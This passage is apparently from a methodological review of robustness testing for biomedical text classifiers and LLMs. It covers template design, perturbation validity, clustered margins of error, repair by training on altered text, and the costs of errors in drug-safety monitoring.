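A tester can look for such cues by training a simple word-counting classifier on half of the templates and running it on the other half. If it does well, single words predict the label. The tester can then include the cue in templates for both labels, for instance by adding "The weight loss is no problem, I was trying to slim down" to the templates for welcome effects.

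### Templates and real text

The template sentences are nearly as long as the tweets (an average of 15 to 17 words, compared with 16 to 18 for the tweets), but they are tidier, and a model fine-tuned on tweets might misclassify them because of their style alone.

Evidence from another task suggests that templates can make models look worse. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) gave 16 encoders sentences with a missing word, such as a birthplace or a gene. Two of the data sets had both a template and a natural sentence for the same fact. Average accuracy was 21% on natural sentences and 11% on templates in one, and 9.4% and 2.5% in the other. BERT-large fell from 72% to 30%. The models' ranking also changed, with RoBERTa-large dropping from 7th to 12th on one data set. On biomedical text, though, the same three models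 led with both methods.

Part of this gap comes from the sentences' content, not their style. A template might read "Tan Jiexi (born ...)", while the natural sentence gives the day and month and leaves only the year blank, which indicates what kind of answer is needed. Shaier and colleagues' numbers also don't transfer to classifiers, because they measure recall of facts.

The best way to answer this objection is with control templates, written in the same style but with nothing difficult in them. The ADE suite has some by accident. Both models recognised ADEs in the cheerful posts and in the one-time sentences at least about as often as in real tweets, so a tidy style doesn't by itself stop them from finding an ADE. The suite has no equivalent controls for the no-ADE label, such as "I started zoloft today", and they would be worth adding. Real examples are even better, because templates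 can't be the cause of any errors on them. When trained without denials, Scaboro and colleagues' encoders produced about one false positive per real denial.

### Edits that change the meaning

The most serious objection to perturbation tests is that changing the words can change the meaning, so a classifier may be right to give a different answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One of them, TextFooler, turned a film described as "always watchable yet hardly memorable" into one described as "just memorable". The classifier switched from negative to positive, which counted as a successful attack, although the new sentence is arguably more positive.

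People rated how strongly they agreed that edits by two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the text, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The study proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

Later papers don't always report these results correctly. Alkaeed and colleagues give the share of edits that failed to preserve meaning as 38% in one place and 10% to 15% in another, where they also write that 45% introduced grammatical errors. In the original paper, 38% is the share of edits that introduced grammatical errors (50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack). The original paper reports how well the edits preserved meaning as average ratings, which can't be converted into a percentage of bad edits.

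Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by requiring closer similarity between the swapped words and between the whole sentences, and by rejecting any edit that a grammar checker flagged. Ratings rose to about 4. The attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the data set. Most of the apparent fragility depended on edits that the stricter rules exclude, though a strict filter also rejects some valid edits.

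Even a few edits that change a text's meaning can distort a flip rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits change the meaning, and a good model rightly changes its label on 40 of them. Suppose it also wrongly changes its label on 19 of the 950 harmless edits, or 2%. The tester counts 59 failures and reports a flip rate of 5.9%, when the true rate is 2%. Of those 59 "failures", 40 are correct answers. This share can be even higher if a program searches for edits that change the label, as TextFooler does.

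Human review helps, but the results depend on how the question is worded. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, two judges rated the original and altered texts as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues object that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Asking directly about meaning is better, but judges still disagree. In Morris and colleagues' survey, only about 5 of 10 judges on average chose the same point on the scale.

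Automatic checks can't fully replace human review. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) found that a significant portion of the texts that leading attacks produce would fail human review, and that grammar checkers don't match how people perceive errors. The 38% above came from a grammar checker, so human readers might give a different figure. For medical text, the best available practice is probably a combination of checks like the three-stage process used by Alkaeed and colleagues, with more than one clinician at the final stage.

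### When a new wording changes the conclusion

A template can be natural, correctly labelled and free of cues and still give an unrepresentative result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) manually reworded templates that other researchers had used to measure social bias, for example by changing the tense or switching from active to passive. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions. They tested RoBERTa, fine-tuned for the tasks that required it.

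One study of sentiment analysis reworded 7 templates in 40 ways and tested whether the model scored sentences about men and women differently. The conclusion changed in 13 of the 40. Nine went from a significant difference in favour of men to no significant difference, one reversed direction, and three went from no significant difference to one in favour of men.

Rewording the template changed the results more on other tasks. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, switching the template from active to passive changed the gender difference from −0.114 to +0.175. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the model associated 22% of positive traits more with men when the template was "[person] is [trait]", 67% when "was" replaced "is", and 6% when "can be described as" did.

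For sentiment analysis, these results are less serious than they look, because two thirds of the conclusions held and a very small change can move a result across the threshold for statistical significance. The fill-in-the-blank results are harder to dismiss, because the answer depended almost entirely on which of three ordinary phrasings the tester chose. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reached findings consistent with these, using more models and more ways of constructing the tests.

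Both studies concern bias in general English, but MacPhail and colleagues found the same thing with drug reactions. Pass rates varied between templates in every test except the one for beneficial effects.

### What 825 cases are worth

If results depend on the template, then 75 fill-ins of one template are not 75 separate pieces of evidence. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

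deff = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template, and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same template. If ρ is 0, every fill-in counts as a new observation. If ρ is 1, all fill-ins of a template pass or fail together, and the suite has only as many observations as templates. The usual 95% margin grows by the square root of the design effect:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) × √deff

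MacPhail and colleagues ran 825 denials, made from 11 templates with 75 fill-ins each, and BioRedditBERT passed 92% of them. The margin of error is 2 points if all the cases are independent. If we assume a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between cases from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 74 × 0.5 = 38. The 825 cases then carry about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the margin grows to 11 points.

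An interval of 92% ± 11 extends past 100%, a sign that the formula is breaking down. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, gives roughly 73% to 98% for 22 cases. So BioRedditBERT probably handles most simple denials, but the test can't distinguish an excellent model from one that misreads a quarter of the ways people phrase such denials.

Nobody has published ρ for this suite, so 0.5 is a guess. The closest measurement is in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which estimated about 0.74 for a small model on school maths problems generated from templates. That figure used scores averaged over 16 attempts, which removes random variation and raises the correlation. For programming tasks grouped by software project, the typical value was about 0.04. The correlation depends on both the model and the test, so testers should estimate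 it from their own results. The table gives the margins for a range of values.

| ρ | Design effect | Margin on 92% of 825 denials | Margin on the 19-point gap (60% and 41% of 300 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±2 | ±8 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | ±5 | ±23 |
| 0.3 | 23.2 | ±9 | ±38 |
| 0.5 | 38 | ±11 | ±48 |
| 0.74 | 55.8 | ±14 | ±59 |

All of this assumes the tester wants to know how a model handles a kind of statement in general. The narrow margin is right for someone who cares only about these 11 patterns. The formula also leaves out some uncertainty, because the same 15 reactions recur in every template, each appearing in 55 of the 825 denials.

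In Qiu's tests, scores on 100 maths problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With 10 versions each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the right value only 51% of the time. Miller (2024) found a similar problem outside templates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Standard errors on a reading test with many questions per passage tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of one question as a single unit for the same reason, and testers who reword clinical cases should treat the versions of each case the same way.

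The remedy is to write more templates rather than add fill-ins. With ρ at 0.5, cutting the fill-ins per template from 75 to 5 would reduce 825 cases to 55 but widen the margin on the denials only from about 11 to 12 points. MacPhail and colleagues had written 137 variations of their negation templates, but used one variation of each basic template to keep the number of cases manageable. Running all 137 with 5 fill-ins each would have taken 685 cases, fewer than the 1,125 they ran. Variations on the same basic sentence aren't fully independent either, but they would reveal more about the effect of wording than another 70 combinations of drug and symptom.

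### Two models on four templates

The 300 test cases that place an ADE next to an unrelated negation come from four templates. On these cases, BioRedditBERT scored 60% and XLM-RoBERTa 41%. As the table shows, this gap is clear if the cases are independent but falls within the margin of error if they are strongly correlated. A correlation (ρ) above about 0.07 is enough to make the margin of error wider than the gap.

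That calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, which is too pessimistic. Both read the same sentences, so a tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each template and study the differences. A template that is hard for both then does little harm to the comparison. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

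where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can reveal differences several times smaller. (Averaging does nothing for an encoder, which gives the same answer each time.) In this case, with ρ at 0.5, r would have to be about 0.85 across templates before the margin shrank to 19 points.

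The individual differences would show whether it does. Suppose BioRedditBERT led by 25, 22, 15 and 14 points on the four templates. The average lead would be 19 points, and a t-test, which allows for the small number of templates, would give a margin of error of about 9. If the differences were 60, 30, 0 and −14, the average would still be 19, but the margin of error would be about 52. MacPhail and colleagues published a histogram of pass rates by template for each model, but these don't show which score belongs to which template. The templates and code are public, so anybody could rerun the comparison.

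Even then, four templates are very few. If the two models were equally good and each had an even chance of winning any template, one of them would win all four 12.5% of the time. It takes at least six templates to bring that below 5%. Resampling the templates, a common way to get margins of error for grouped data, is also unreliable with so few. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the standard correction for grouped questions gives intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly was reliable at every sample size.

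The beneficial-effect result holds after this adjustment. BioRedditBERT passed 9 of the 120 cases, which seem to come from six basic templates. With ρ at 0.5, the 120 cases are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the upper end of the Wilson interval is still about 35%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This was also the only test where results did not vary by template, so the model's failure on it is the best supported in the suite.

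### A prompt that supplies the answer

Templates for testing LLMs can be faulty in a way that those for encoders can't, because the tester also writes the model's instructions. In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) tested whether irrelevant social details affect LLMs' judgements about drug safety. They took 1,000 reports about adult cancer patients from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events. For each report, they gave the models the patient's age, sex, weight, disease and medication and asked whether the reported event would happen, yes or no.

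They then added one of 25 personas, such as "a homeowner" or "a person experiencing homelessness", and told the model to take the role of a general practitioner, a specialist or a patient. In the prompt, they said that the answer without any role or persona was "Yes", then told the model to incorporate the persona and re-evaluate based strictly on the updated context.

The models were GPT-4o and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small model adapted to medicine. All 1,000 events had been reported, so the correct answer was always "Yes" and accuracy was the share of "Yes" answers. Some of the results for the general practitioner role follow.

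| Persona | GPT-4o, "Yes" | Bio-Medical-Llama, "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing homelessness | 76.3% | 73.0% |
| Homeowner | 51.8% | 50.1% |
| Less than high school education | 59.8% | 73.7% |
| Postgraduate degree | 54.8% | 45.9% |
| Uninsured | 58.1% | 66.9% |
| Privately insured | 49.6% | 49.1% |
| Arabic-speaking | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| English-speaking | 67.0% | 40.8% |

Liu and colleagues treat the stated "Yes" as a controlled baseline and any departure from it as bias. But they report no run without a persona, so the baseline is assumed rather than measured. The prompt also implies that the answer should change. The model receives an answer and one new fact, with an instruction to evaluate again based on that fact, so a cooperative reader would assume the fact matters. Results for the English-speaking persona suggest that this happened. Speaking English is unremarkable in an American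 report, yet Bio-Medical-Llama departed from the supplied answer in 59% of cases. The confusing instruction is a more likely explanation than prejudice against English speakers.

The hint alone can't explain the differences between personas, because it was the same for all of them. GPT-4o answered "Yes" 24.5 points more often for a homeless person than for a homeowner on the same 1,000 reports, and Bio-Medical-Llama's gap was 22.9 points. Some of the written justifications were bad, such as one linking high-school graduates to hair loss from chemotherapy. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that when a prompt tells these two models to take a social detail into account, their answers depend on which detail it is.

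The study doesn't show that the models would use details such as homelessness unprompted, or how large the effect would be in an ordinary prompt. It used 1,000 reports but only one prompt template, so its published margins of about 3 points don't measure how much the wording of the prompt matters. A program that always answered "Yes" would score 100% on the study's "accuracy" measure, so a higher score for homeless patients means only that the models more often expected harm.

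The details may also be relevant. Some of GPT-4o's justifications concern overdoses, and homelessness may well affect overdose risk. The prompt also leaves unclear whom the persona describes, because it attaches the persona to the role the model is playing and not explicitly to the patient.

Another of the study's arguments has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose for many groups when they left out the answers that cited the persona as a reason, and they took this as evidence of bias beyond the explicit references. But the persona was nearly the only reason the prompt offered for moving from "Yes" to "No", so leaving out those answers would be expected to remove many of the "No" answers and raise accuracy.

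A better version of the test would drop the supplied answer and the instruction to re-evaluate, include events that did not happen, and try several wordings. It would also need a run with no persona and one with a trivial detail, such as the patient's favourite colour. The run without a persona would have added only 3,000 answers per model to the 75,000 that the design already required.

### What a pass can show

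The same faults can also let a model pass a test it should fail, and these errors are easier to miss because people are less likely to investigate a pass. For example, the two ADE models scored over 90% on denials. Without the test of unrelated negations, those scores would have looked like evidence that the models could handle negation.

A perfect score doesn't prove that a model is robust either. The ordinary formula gives a margin of error of zero when a model passes every test, which Bowyer and colleagues cite as one of the formula's failures. Suppose a model passed every fill-in of all 11 denial templates. If the templates were a random sample of the ways people deny a reaction, the model could still fail on up to 24% of those ways, because a model with that failure rate would pass 11 random templates about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹). Lowering the limit to 5% would take about 59 templates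 without a failure.

Templates are the sentences their writers thought of, not a random sample. A patient who tweets "No pain no inflammation no nothinggggh" may phrase things in a way no tester would think of.

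## Can a model be repaired by training on altered text?

Training encoders on altered text makes them better at handling the same alterations, often with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. The gains shrink, and sometimes vanish, when a test covers an ability the training left out.

### Adding altered examples

The simplest remedy is to alter some of the training texts, keep their labels, and fine-tune the model on both versions. When a program generates the alterations by searching for changes that fool the model, researchers call this adversarial training.

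Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, tested training on altered text with four encoders and five tasks, such as classifying how a treatment relates to a disease. They used four attack programs, which typically remove each word in turn to see how far the model's confidence falls, then misspell the most important words or swap them for near-synonyms. The encoders averaged about 88 out of 100 on the original texts. Attacks on letters lowered their scores by 21 points, and attacks on words lowered them by 18.9. Ordinary noise does less damage because it isn't targeted at a model's weak points.

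The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies on a mixture of original and attacked texts. Scores on attacked texts rose by 11.5 points when the training used only letter attacks, 9.2 with only word attacks, and 13.2 with both, an average gain of 11.3. With both, the average score on attacked texts reached about 81, and the gap between original and attacked texts fell from 20 points to 10. Scores on the original texts also rose, by an average of 2.4 points across the three versions of the training.

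Training on letter attacks also helped somewhat against word attacks. The test mixed the two about equally, and scores on it rose by 11.5 points. If the training had helped only against letter attacks, scores on those would have had to rise by about 23 points. The models would then have scored higher on misspelled text than on clean text, which is hardly plausible.

However, the same four programs produced the attacks for training and for testing. The paper also doesn't state whether the researchers ran new attacks on the repaired models or reused the texts that had fooled the old ones. Reusing those texts would make the repair look more effective than it is, because it wouldn't test for new weak points.

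### Keeping the labels true

This method assumes that the old label still fits the altered text. One of Moradi and Samwald's examples suggests that it sometimes doesn't. BioBERT had to decide whether a patient's test results imply "an acute STEMI", a type of heart attack. When the attack changed "acute" to "severe", BioBERT changed its answer from "follows" to "neutral", and Moradi and Samwald counted this as an error. But "acute" means sudden, and a sudden heart attack need not be severe, so "neutral" is a defensible answer. A model trained on many such pairs will learn to treat the two words as interchangeable.

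LLMs write more natural variants than these programs, but they can drop or invent facts. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, give an example in which an LLM rephrased a made-up discharge note and left out two of the patient's three medicines. Their remedy is to have a small medical model mark the important terms first and to tell the LLM not to change them. Let p be the chance that the LLM corrupts an important term when nothing restrains it, r the share of important terms that the small model finds, and ε the chance that the LLM changes a marked term anyway. The expected share of corrupted terms is then at most

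rε + (1 − r)p

For example, if p is 20%, r is 90% and ε is 2%, the share falls from 20% to 3.8%. The small model doesn't need to be very good, because any r above zero lowers the share as long as ε is smaller than p. But the marked terms are things like diseases and symptoms, so a rewrite could in principle keep "nausea" and lose the "no" in front of it, which would reverse the label for an ADE classifier.

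### Hiding names and penalising topics

Other remedies are meant to stop a model from relying on the wrong features. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) worked with an encoder that labels research articles by type and design, such as "case report" or "randomized controlled trial". Researchers run randomized trials in every field of medicine, so the disease or drug should rarely affect the label. But a model may learn that articles about certain drugs are usually trials, and then miss a trial on an unusual subject.

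The data set has 166,192 articles, of which 33,205 form the test set. The researchers altered the articles using software that finds medical terms listed in the Unified Medical Language System, a large thesaurus. They replaced names of drugs, diseases, body parts, genes, places and bodily processes. The mild version of the test uses synonyms, so "colorectal cancer" becomes "large intestine cancer". The harshest version replaces every such term with a different one of the same type, so "colorectal cancer" might become "bladder cancer", and also deletes, inserts or swaps words at random.

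The researchers compared three training strategies with ordinary fine-tuning. The first, entity masking, replaces certain types of term with a marker that gives only the type, such as "disorder" or "chemical". They masked terms in only half of the training articles so that the model was still trained on some real names.

The second strategy is domain-adversarial training. It adds a second classifier, which tries to predict the article's topic from the encoder's numerical summary of the text. There are 53 topics, taken from the subject headings of the US National Library of Medicine. At each training step, the topic classifier adjusts its own weights to predict the topic better, and the encoder adjusts its weights to make that harder. A "gradient reversal layer" between them does this by flipping the sign of the topic classifier's error signal. In simplified form, the encoder's weights θ change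 as follows:

θ ← θ − η × (∂L_task/∂θ − λ × ∂L_topic/∂θ)

L_task is the error on study designs, L_topic is the error on topics, and η sets the size of the step. Without the minus sign before λ, the encoder would learn to represent topics more clearly. The total loss is L_task + λ(p) × L_topic, and the weight λ grows as training proceeds:

λ(p) = 0.5 × (2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1)

Here p is the share of the maximum training time that has passed. λ starts at 0, reaches 0.23 after a tenth of the time and is close to 0.5 by halfway. This lets the encoder learn something about the task before the penalty becomes strong. The researchers excluded subject headings that describe methods, such as "Double-Blind Method", because penalising those would remove the evidence the classifier needs.

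The third strategy combines the other two. The table shows micro-averaged F1 on the original test articles and on the harshest altered version. The last column shows the share of correctly assigned labels that the model no longer assigned after the alteration.

| Training | F1, original | F1, altered | Drop | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.668 | 0.573 | 0.095 | 25.4% |
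| Entity masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 0.067 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 0.095 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 0.067 | 19.9% |

Masking accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Domain-adversarial training barely helped on altered text, although it took 19.8 hours instead of 11.25. It slightly raised F1 on the original articles, but the published margins of error come from resampling the test articles and don't account for chance differences between training runs. Even the combined strategy recovered only about a third of the loss.

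The last column makes the repair look somewhat better than it is, because a model can keep more correct labels just by assigning more labels overall. The combined strategy did make the model assign labels more readily. On the original articles, its recall rose from 0.658 to 0.691, while its precision fell from 0.677 to 0.652. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold for assigning a label, also improved on altered text, from 0.637 to 0.664, so the gain isn't just the effect of a lower threshold.

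When the researchers masked every training article, F1 fell to 0.661 on the original articles and 0.591 on the altered ones. Some names are real evidence about the label. The ordinary model correctly recognised an article on a randomized trial in pigs as a veterinary trial, but the combined model missed it, apparently because it had learned to ignore the topic "Animals". Ming and colleagues similarly argue that a phrase like "a 45-year-old man" is a legitimate clue that an article is a case report.

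An ADE classifier would raise the same difficulty. Masking would turn many posts into "After taking a chemical, I had a disorder", which might lead a model to rely on the order of events. It would also hide whether the disorder is a likely side effect or the illness that the drug treats. Software that looks up terms in a thesaurus would probably also miss many phrases patients use.

Masking and the altered test also cover the same six types of term, found with the same software. The model was trained on text with those terms hidden, then tested on text with them changed. This is a fair test of whether it can ignore those terms, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle other changes.

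### Correcting the text first

A developer can also leave the model alone and clean up its input. Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, built a spelling corrector for text damaged by scanning or by extraction from PDF files. For each unfamiliar word, it lists known words that are at most two letter changes away and scores each candidate c:

score(c) = w₁ log P(c) + w₂ log P(c | previous word) + w₃ log P(next word | c) − α × (number of changes)

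The corrector replaces a word only if the best candidate beats the original by a set margin. It also skips words of three letters or fewer and strings that look like medical codes, such as "IL-6". This caution makes sense because a wrong correction could turn one drug name into another.

The researchers tested it on 10,000 abstracts about COVID-19, which a simple word-frequency model sorted into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. They ran the model four times:

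| Input | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.7732 |
| Text with artificial errors | 0.7654 |
| The same text after correction | 0.7717 |
| Clean text after correction | 0.7721 |

The corrector recovered about 80% of the loss, but the loss was under one point, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.0001 to 0.0122. The fourth run is worth copying in other studies, because a corrector also processes undamaged text. On these figures, correcting every text would help overall only if more than roughly 15% of them were damaged.

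The labels also favour the corrector. A program assigned them by keyword search, and the classifier also weighs individual words, so damaging or repairing a keyword directly affects classification. That may not be true of labels that depend on a whole sentence. When Hassan and colleagues labelled 103 real abstracts by hand and classified them with BioBERT, correction brought no clear benefit, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest one.

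### Why training and test templates must differ

Suppose a developer wants to repair an ADE classifier with MacPhail and colleagues' 825 denials, which come from 11 sentence patterns. If a random half goes into training and the other half into the test, every pattern will appear about 37 times in training. The model can then pass the test by recognising the 11 patterns, without learning anything about denial. To find out whether it has learned more, the developer has to keep whole patterns out of training, and preferably some drug names and symptoms too. Scaboro and colleagues went further by training on denials written by volunteers and testing on real ones.

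In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on part of HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech detectors, and held back different parts for testing. The cases cover 29 behaviours in 11 groups, such as negation, which correspond to what CheckList calls capabilities. The model improved greatly on new cases of behaviours it had been trained on. It also improved on behaviours missing from its training when the training included others from the same group. When a whole group was held back, the model did not improve on that group, and its performance on ordinary tweets got worse.

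One harmless tweet in the ordinary data, a request for a scholarship, had spaces between its letters. The model gave it a 98% probability of being harmless before the repair and 1% afterwards. All the HateCheck cases with spaced-out letters are hateful, because they are meant to catch people who disguise insults, and the model had apparently learned that odd spacing means hate. Training an ADE classifier on a set of denials in which every "not" cancels a reaction could similarly teach it that "not" always means no reaction.

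### Holding out whole capabilities

*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), a larger study, used the CheckList tests for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. Each type of test needs its own training loss. Minimum functionality tests have labels, so the model trains on them as usual. For an invariance test, the loss grows as the prediction for the altered text moves away from the prediction for the original. For a directional test, the loss is −log(1 − e), where e is how far the prediction moved in the wrong direction.

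The table shows results for BERT models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases. Each score is the harmonic mean of the ordinary score and the average pass rate on the tests, so a model must do well on both to score highly.

| Task | No test cases in training | All behaviours in training | Tested behaviour held out | Whole capability held out | Test type held out |
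|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

With the whole capability held out, scores rise by 7.5 points for sentiment and about one point for duplicate questions, but fall for reading comprehension. The second column of scores shows a gain of about 20 points on every task, so most of the apparent repair came from learning the test, though the sentiment models also learned something more general.

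Training a model on one behaviour can harm a closely related one. Swapping the names in "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" preserves the meaning, but swapping them in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes it. A model trained only on the first kind of question may learn that swapping names never matters. The same problem can arise with ADE templates, because in a sentence that begins with "before", either the drug or the symptom may have come first. A model trained only on cases where the symptom came first could learn to label any sentence beginning with "before" as harmless.

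Leaving ordinary data out of the second round of training was far worse. One reading model's share of exact answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, although the model still passed its tests. Models trained this way sometimes answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests labelled 95% of film reviews negative, when about 47% were. The training had rewarded giving the same answer every time, because doing so passes any invariance test.

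The researchers also tried seven techniques meant to help models generalise, and none was consistently the best. Mixing in ordinary data mattered more. In 2023 they advised against training on behavioural tests yet, and the newer clinical studies do not overturn that advice for encoders. The advice concerns reusing the test cases themselves, so it does not rule out separate training examples of a neglected kind of statement, such as the rewritten denials that reduced false alarms in ADE models.

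### Notes from another hospital

A more demanding check is to test the repaired model on real text from somewhere else. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023), the shortcut is the writing style of individual doctors and nurses. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain staff, so a model can learn to recognise the author instead of the condition, which stops working at another hospital.

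The researchers trained PubMedBERT on MIMIC notes and added estimates of how each discharge summary would have looked if someone else had written it. They estimated these from pairs of patients with similar medicines and laboratory results, whose earlier notes had the same author but whose discharge summaries did not. With each note represented as a list of numbers,

new summary of patient A = earlier note of A + (summary of B − earlier note of B)

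The difference in brackets is meant to capture what B's second author contributes. It will also contain some of B's medical history, so the patients have to be similar.

On notes from other hospitals, this raised precision at identifying conditions by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five training runs. It did not help on MIMIC itself. Asking an LLM for more training examples gave the best results on MIMIC, but on the other hospitals' notes it did worse than every remedy designed for new settings. A developer who chose a remedy by scores on held-out MIMIC notes would therefore have picked one that worked less well at other hospitals.

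### Rules in a prompt

Prompting can change an LLM's behaviour without training. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), the prompt contains a written rule for each tested behaviour, for example that typing errors in a question are irrelevant to the answer. Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters generally got worse with the rules, and larger ones improved a little. The average score of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, rose from 59.6 to 60.9 when the prompt also included worked examples.

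Removing the rule for the behaviour under test lowered GPT-3.5's score by at most about two points on any task, compared with 15 points for the fine-tuned BERT on duplicate questions. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has less opportunity to learn the test. The rules had also improved scores very little, so there was less to lose by removing one. They helped most when they settled a matter of definition, such as what counts as neutral, and did the most harm on linguistic abilities such as negation.

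Current LLMs follow instructions far better than GPT-3.5 did, so the gains may well be larger now. But the distinction between definitions and abilities probably still holds. A prompt can settle what counts as an ADE, but telling a model that order matters is unlikely to help if it misreads "before". Developers who write such rules from failed test cases also need new cases to check them, because a prompt can also fit a test too closely.

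## What do the errors cost in drug safety and patient care, and what checks are required?

In drug-safety monitoring, a classifier's errors do the most damage when they affect one drug more than others, because analysts look for drugs that stand out. In patient care, a single error can cause harm. Regulators and expert groups want medical AI to be robust, but they give developers little guidance on how to test for robustness.

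### From a post to a safety signal

A report of a suspected drug reaction goes through collection, triage, data entry, quality review and medical assessment, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). The CIOMS working group included regulators, drug companies and academics. Once reports are in a database, analysts search it for signals, which are pairs of a drug and an event that deserve investigation.

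There are too many reports for experts to study each one closely. FAERS, the US database for reports about drugs, received more than two million in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). In March 2026, the FDA moved this data to a new system, AEMS, which it says publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. The public may therefore see mistaken reports sooner. CIOMS describes much of the research on AI for drug safety as experimental, but some organisations already routinely use software to find duplicate reports, code drug names and sort incoming reports.

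Suppose a patient posts "Lost ten pounds on effexor, finally!" Both of MacPhail and colleagues' models would probably label this an ADE, as they did nearly all welcome effects. If the monitoring team accepts the label, a person or program then codes the post as a standard medical term such as "weight decreased". That term omits "finally", the only word that showed the patient was pleased, so analysts using the coded data cannot tell the post from a complaint.

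Coding can also attach a reaction to the wrong drug. That counts as two errors, because one drug loses a report and another gains one.

### When a report leaves out the dates

Experts may also judge how likely it is that the drug caused the event. Many use the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions. The total score falls into one of four categories: doubtful (0 or less), possible (1 to 4), probable (5 to 8) or definite (9 or more).

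In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 apply this scale to 723 FAERS reports. On the question about timing, the experts gave 0 points in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates. GPT-5.2 often inferred a plausible order of events from the context and gave 2 points, which can raise a verdict from "possible" to "probable".

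The ADE encoders misread the order of events stated in the sentence, but GPT-5.2 supplied an order that was missing from the report. A tester could detect GPT-5.2's error with a directional test, by deleting the dates from a fully dated report and checking that the model stops awarding the points that depend on them.

GPT-5.2's verdict matched the experts' in 45% of cases, and the two sets of total scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Adjusting the model's temperature case by case raised agreement to 72%. However, the adjustment used a measure of agreement with the experts' answers, which a drug-safety team wouldn't have for a new report.

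Lopez and colleagues used a system of four LLM agents to assess 1,562 drug–event pairs and reached 79.4% agreement with reference scores. The agents gathered and summarised evidence, and a junior assessor turned it into scores. A junior assessor had also drafted the reference scores, which a senior expert then reviewed. The 79.4% therefore measures the performance of a person working with AI, and it may be too high if the same junior assessor worked on both sets of scores.

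### Can other reports make up for the missed ones?

Scaboro and colleagues argue that on social media, missing a real drug reaction matters less than reporting a false one. If a system misses "no sleep" in one post, it will probably find "lack of sleep" or "sleepless night" in others, so the reaction will still appear when analysts pool the results. False reports take up experts' time and can distract them from real reactions.

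Official monitoring already depends on something similar. Scaboro and colleagues cite research showing that over 90% of the reactions patients complain about never reach official systems. Those systems can still find signals because they compare drugs with each other instead of trying to count every reaction. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (a / A) / (c / C)

Here a is the number of reports that mention the event among all A reports for the drug, and c is the number that mention it among all C reports for other drugs. A PRR of 1 means that the event is no more common in the drug's reports than in the rest. An approximate 95% interval is

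exp(ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/A + 1/c − 1/C))

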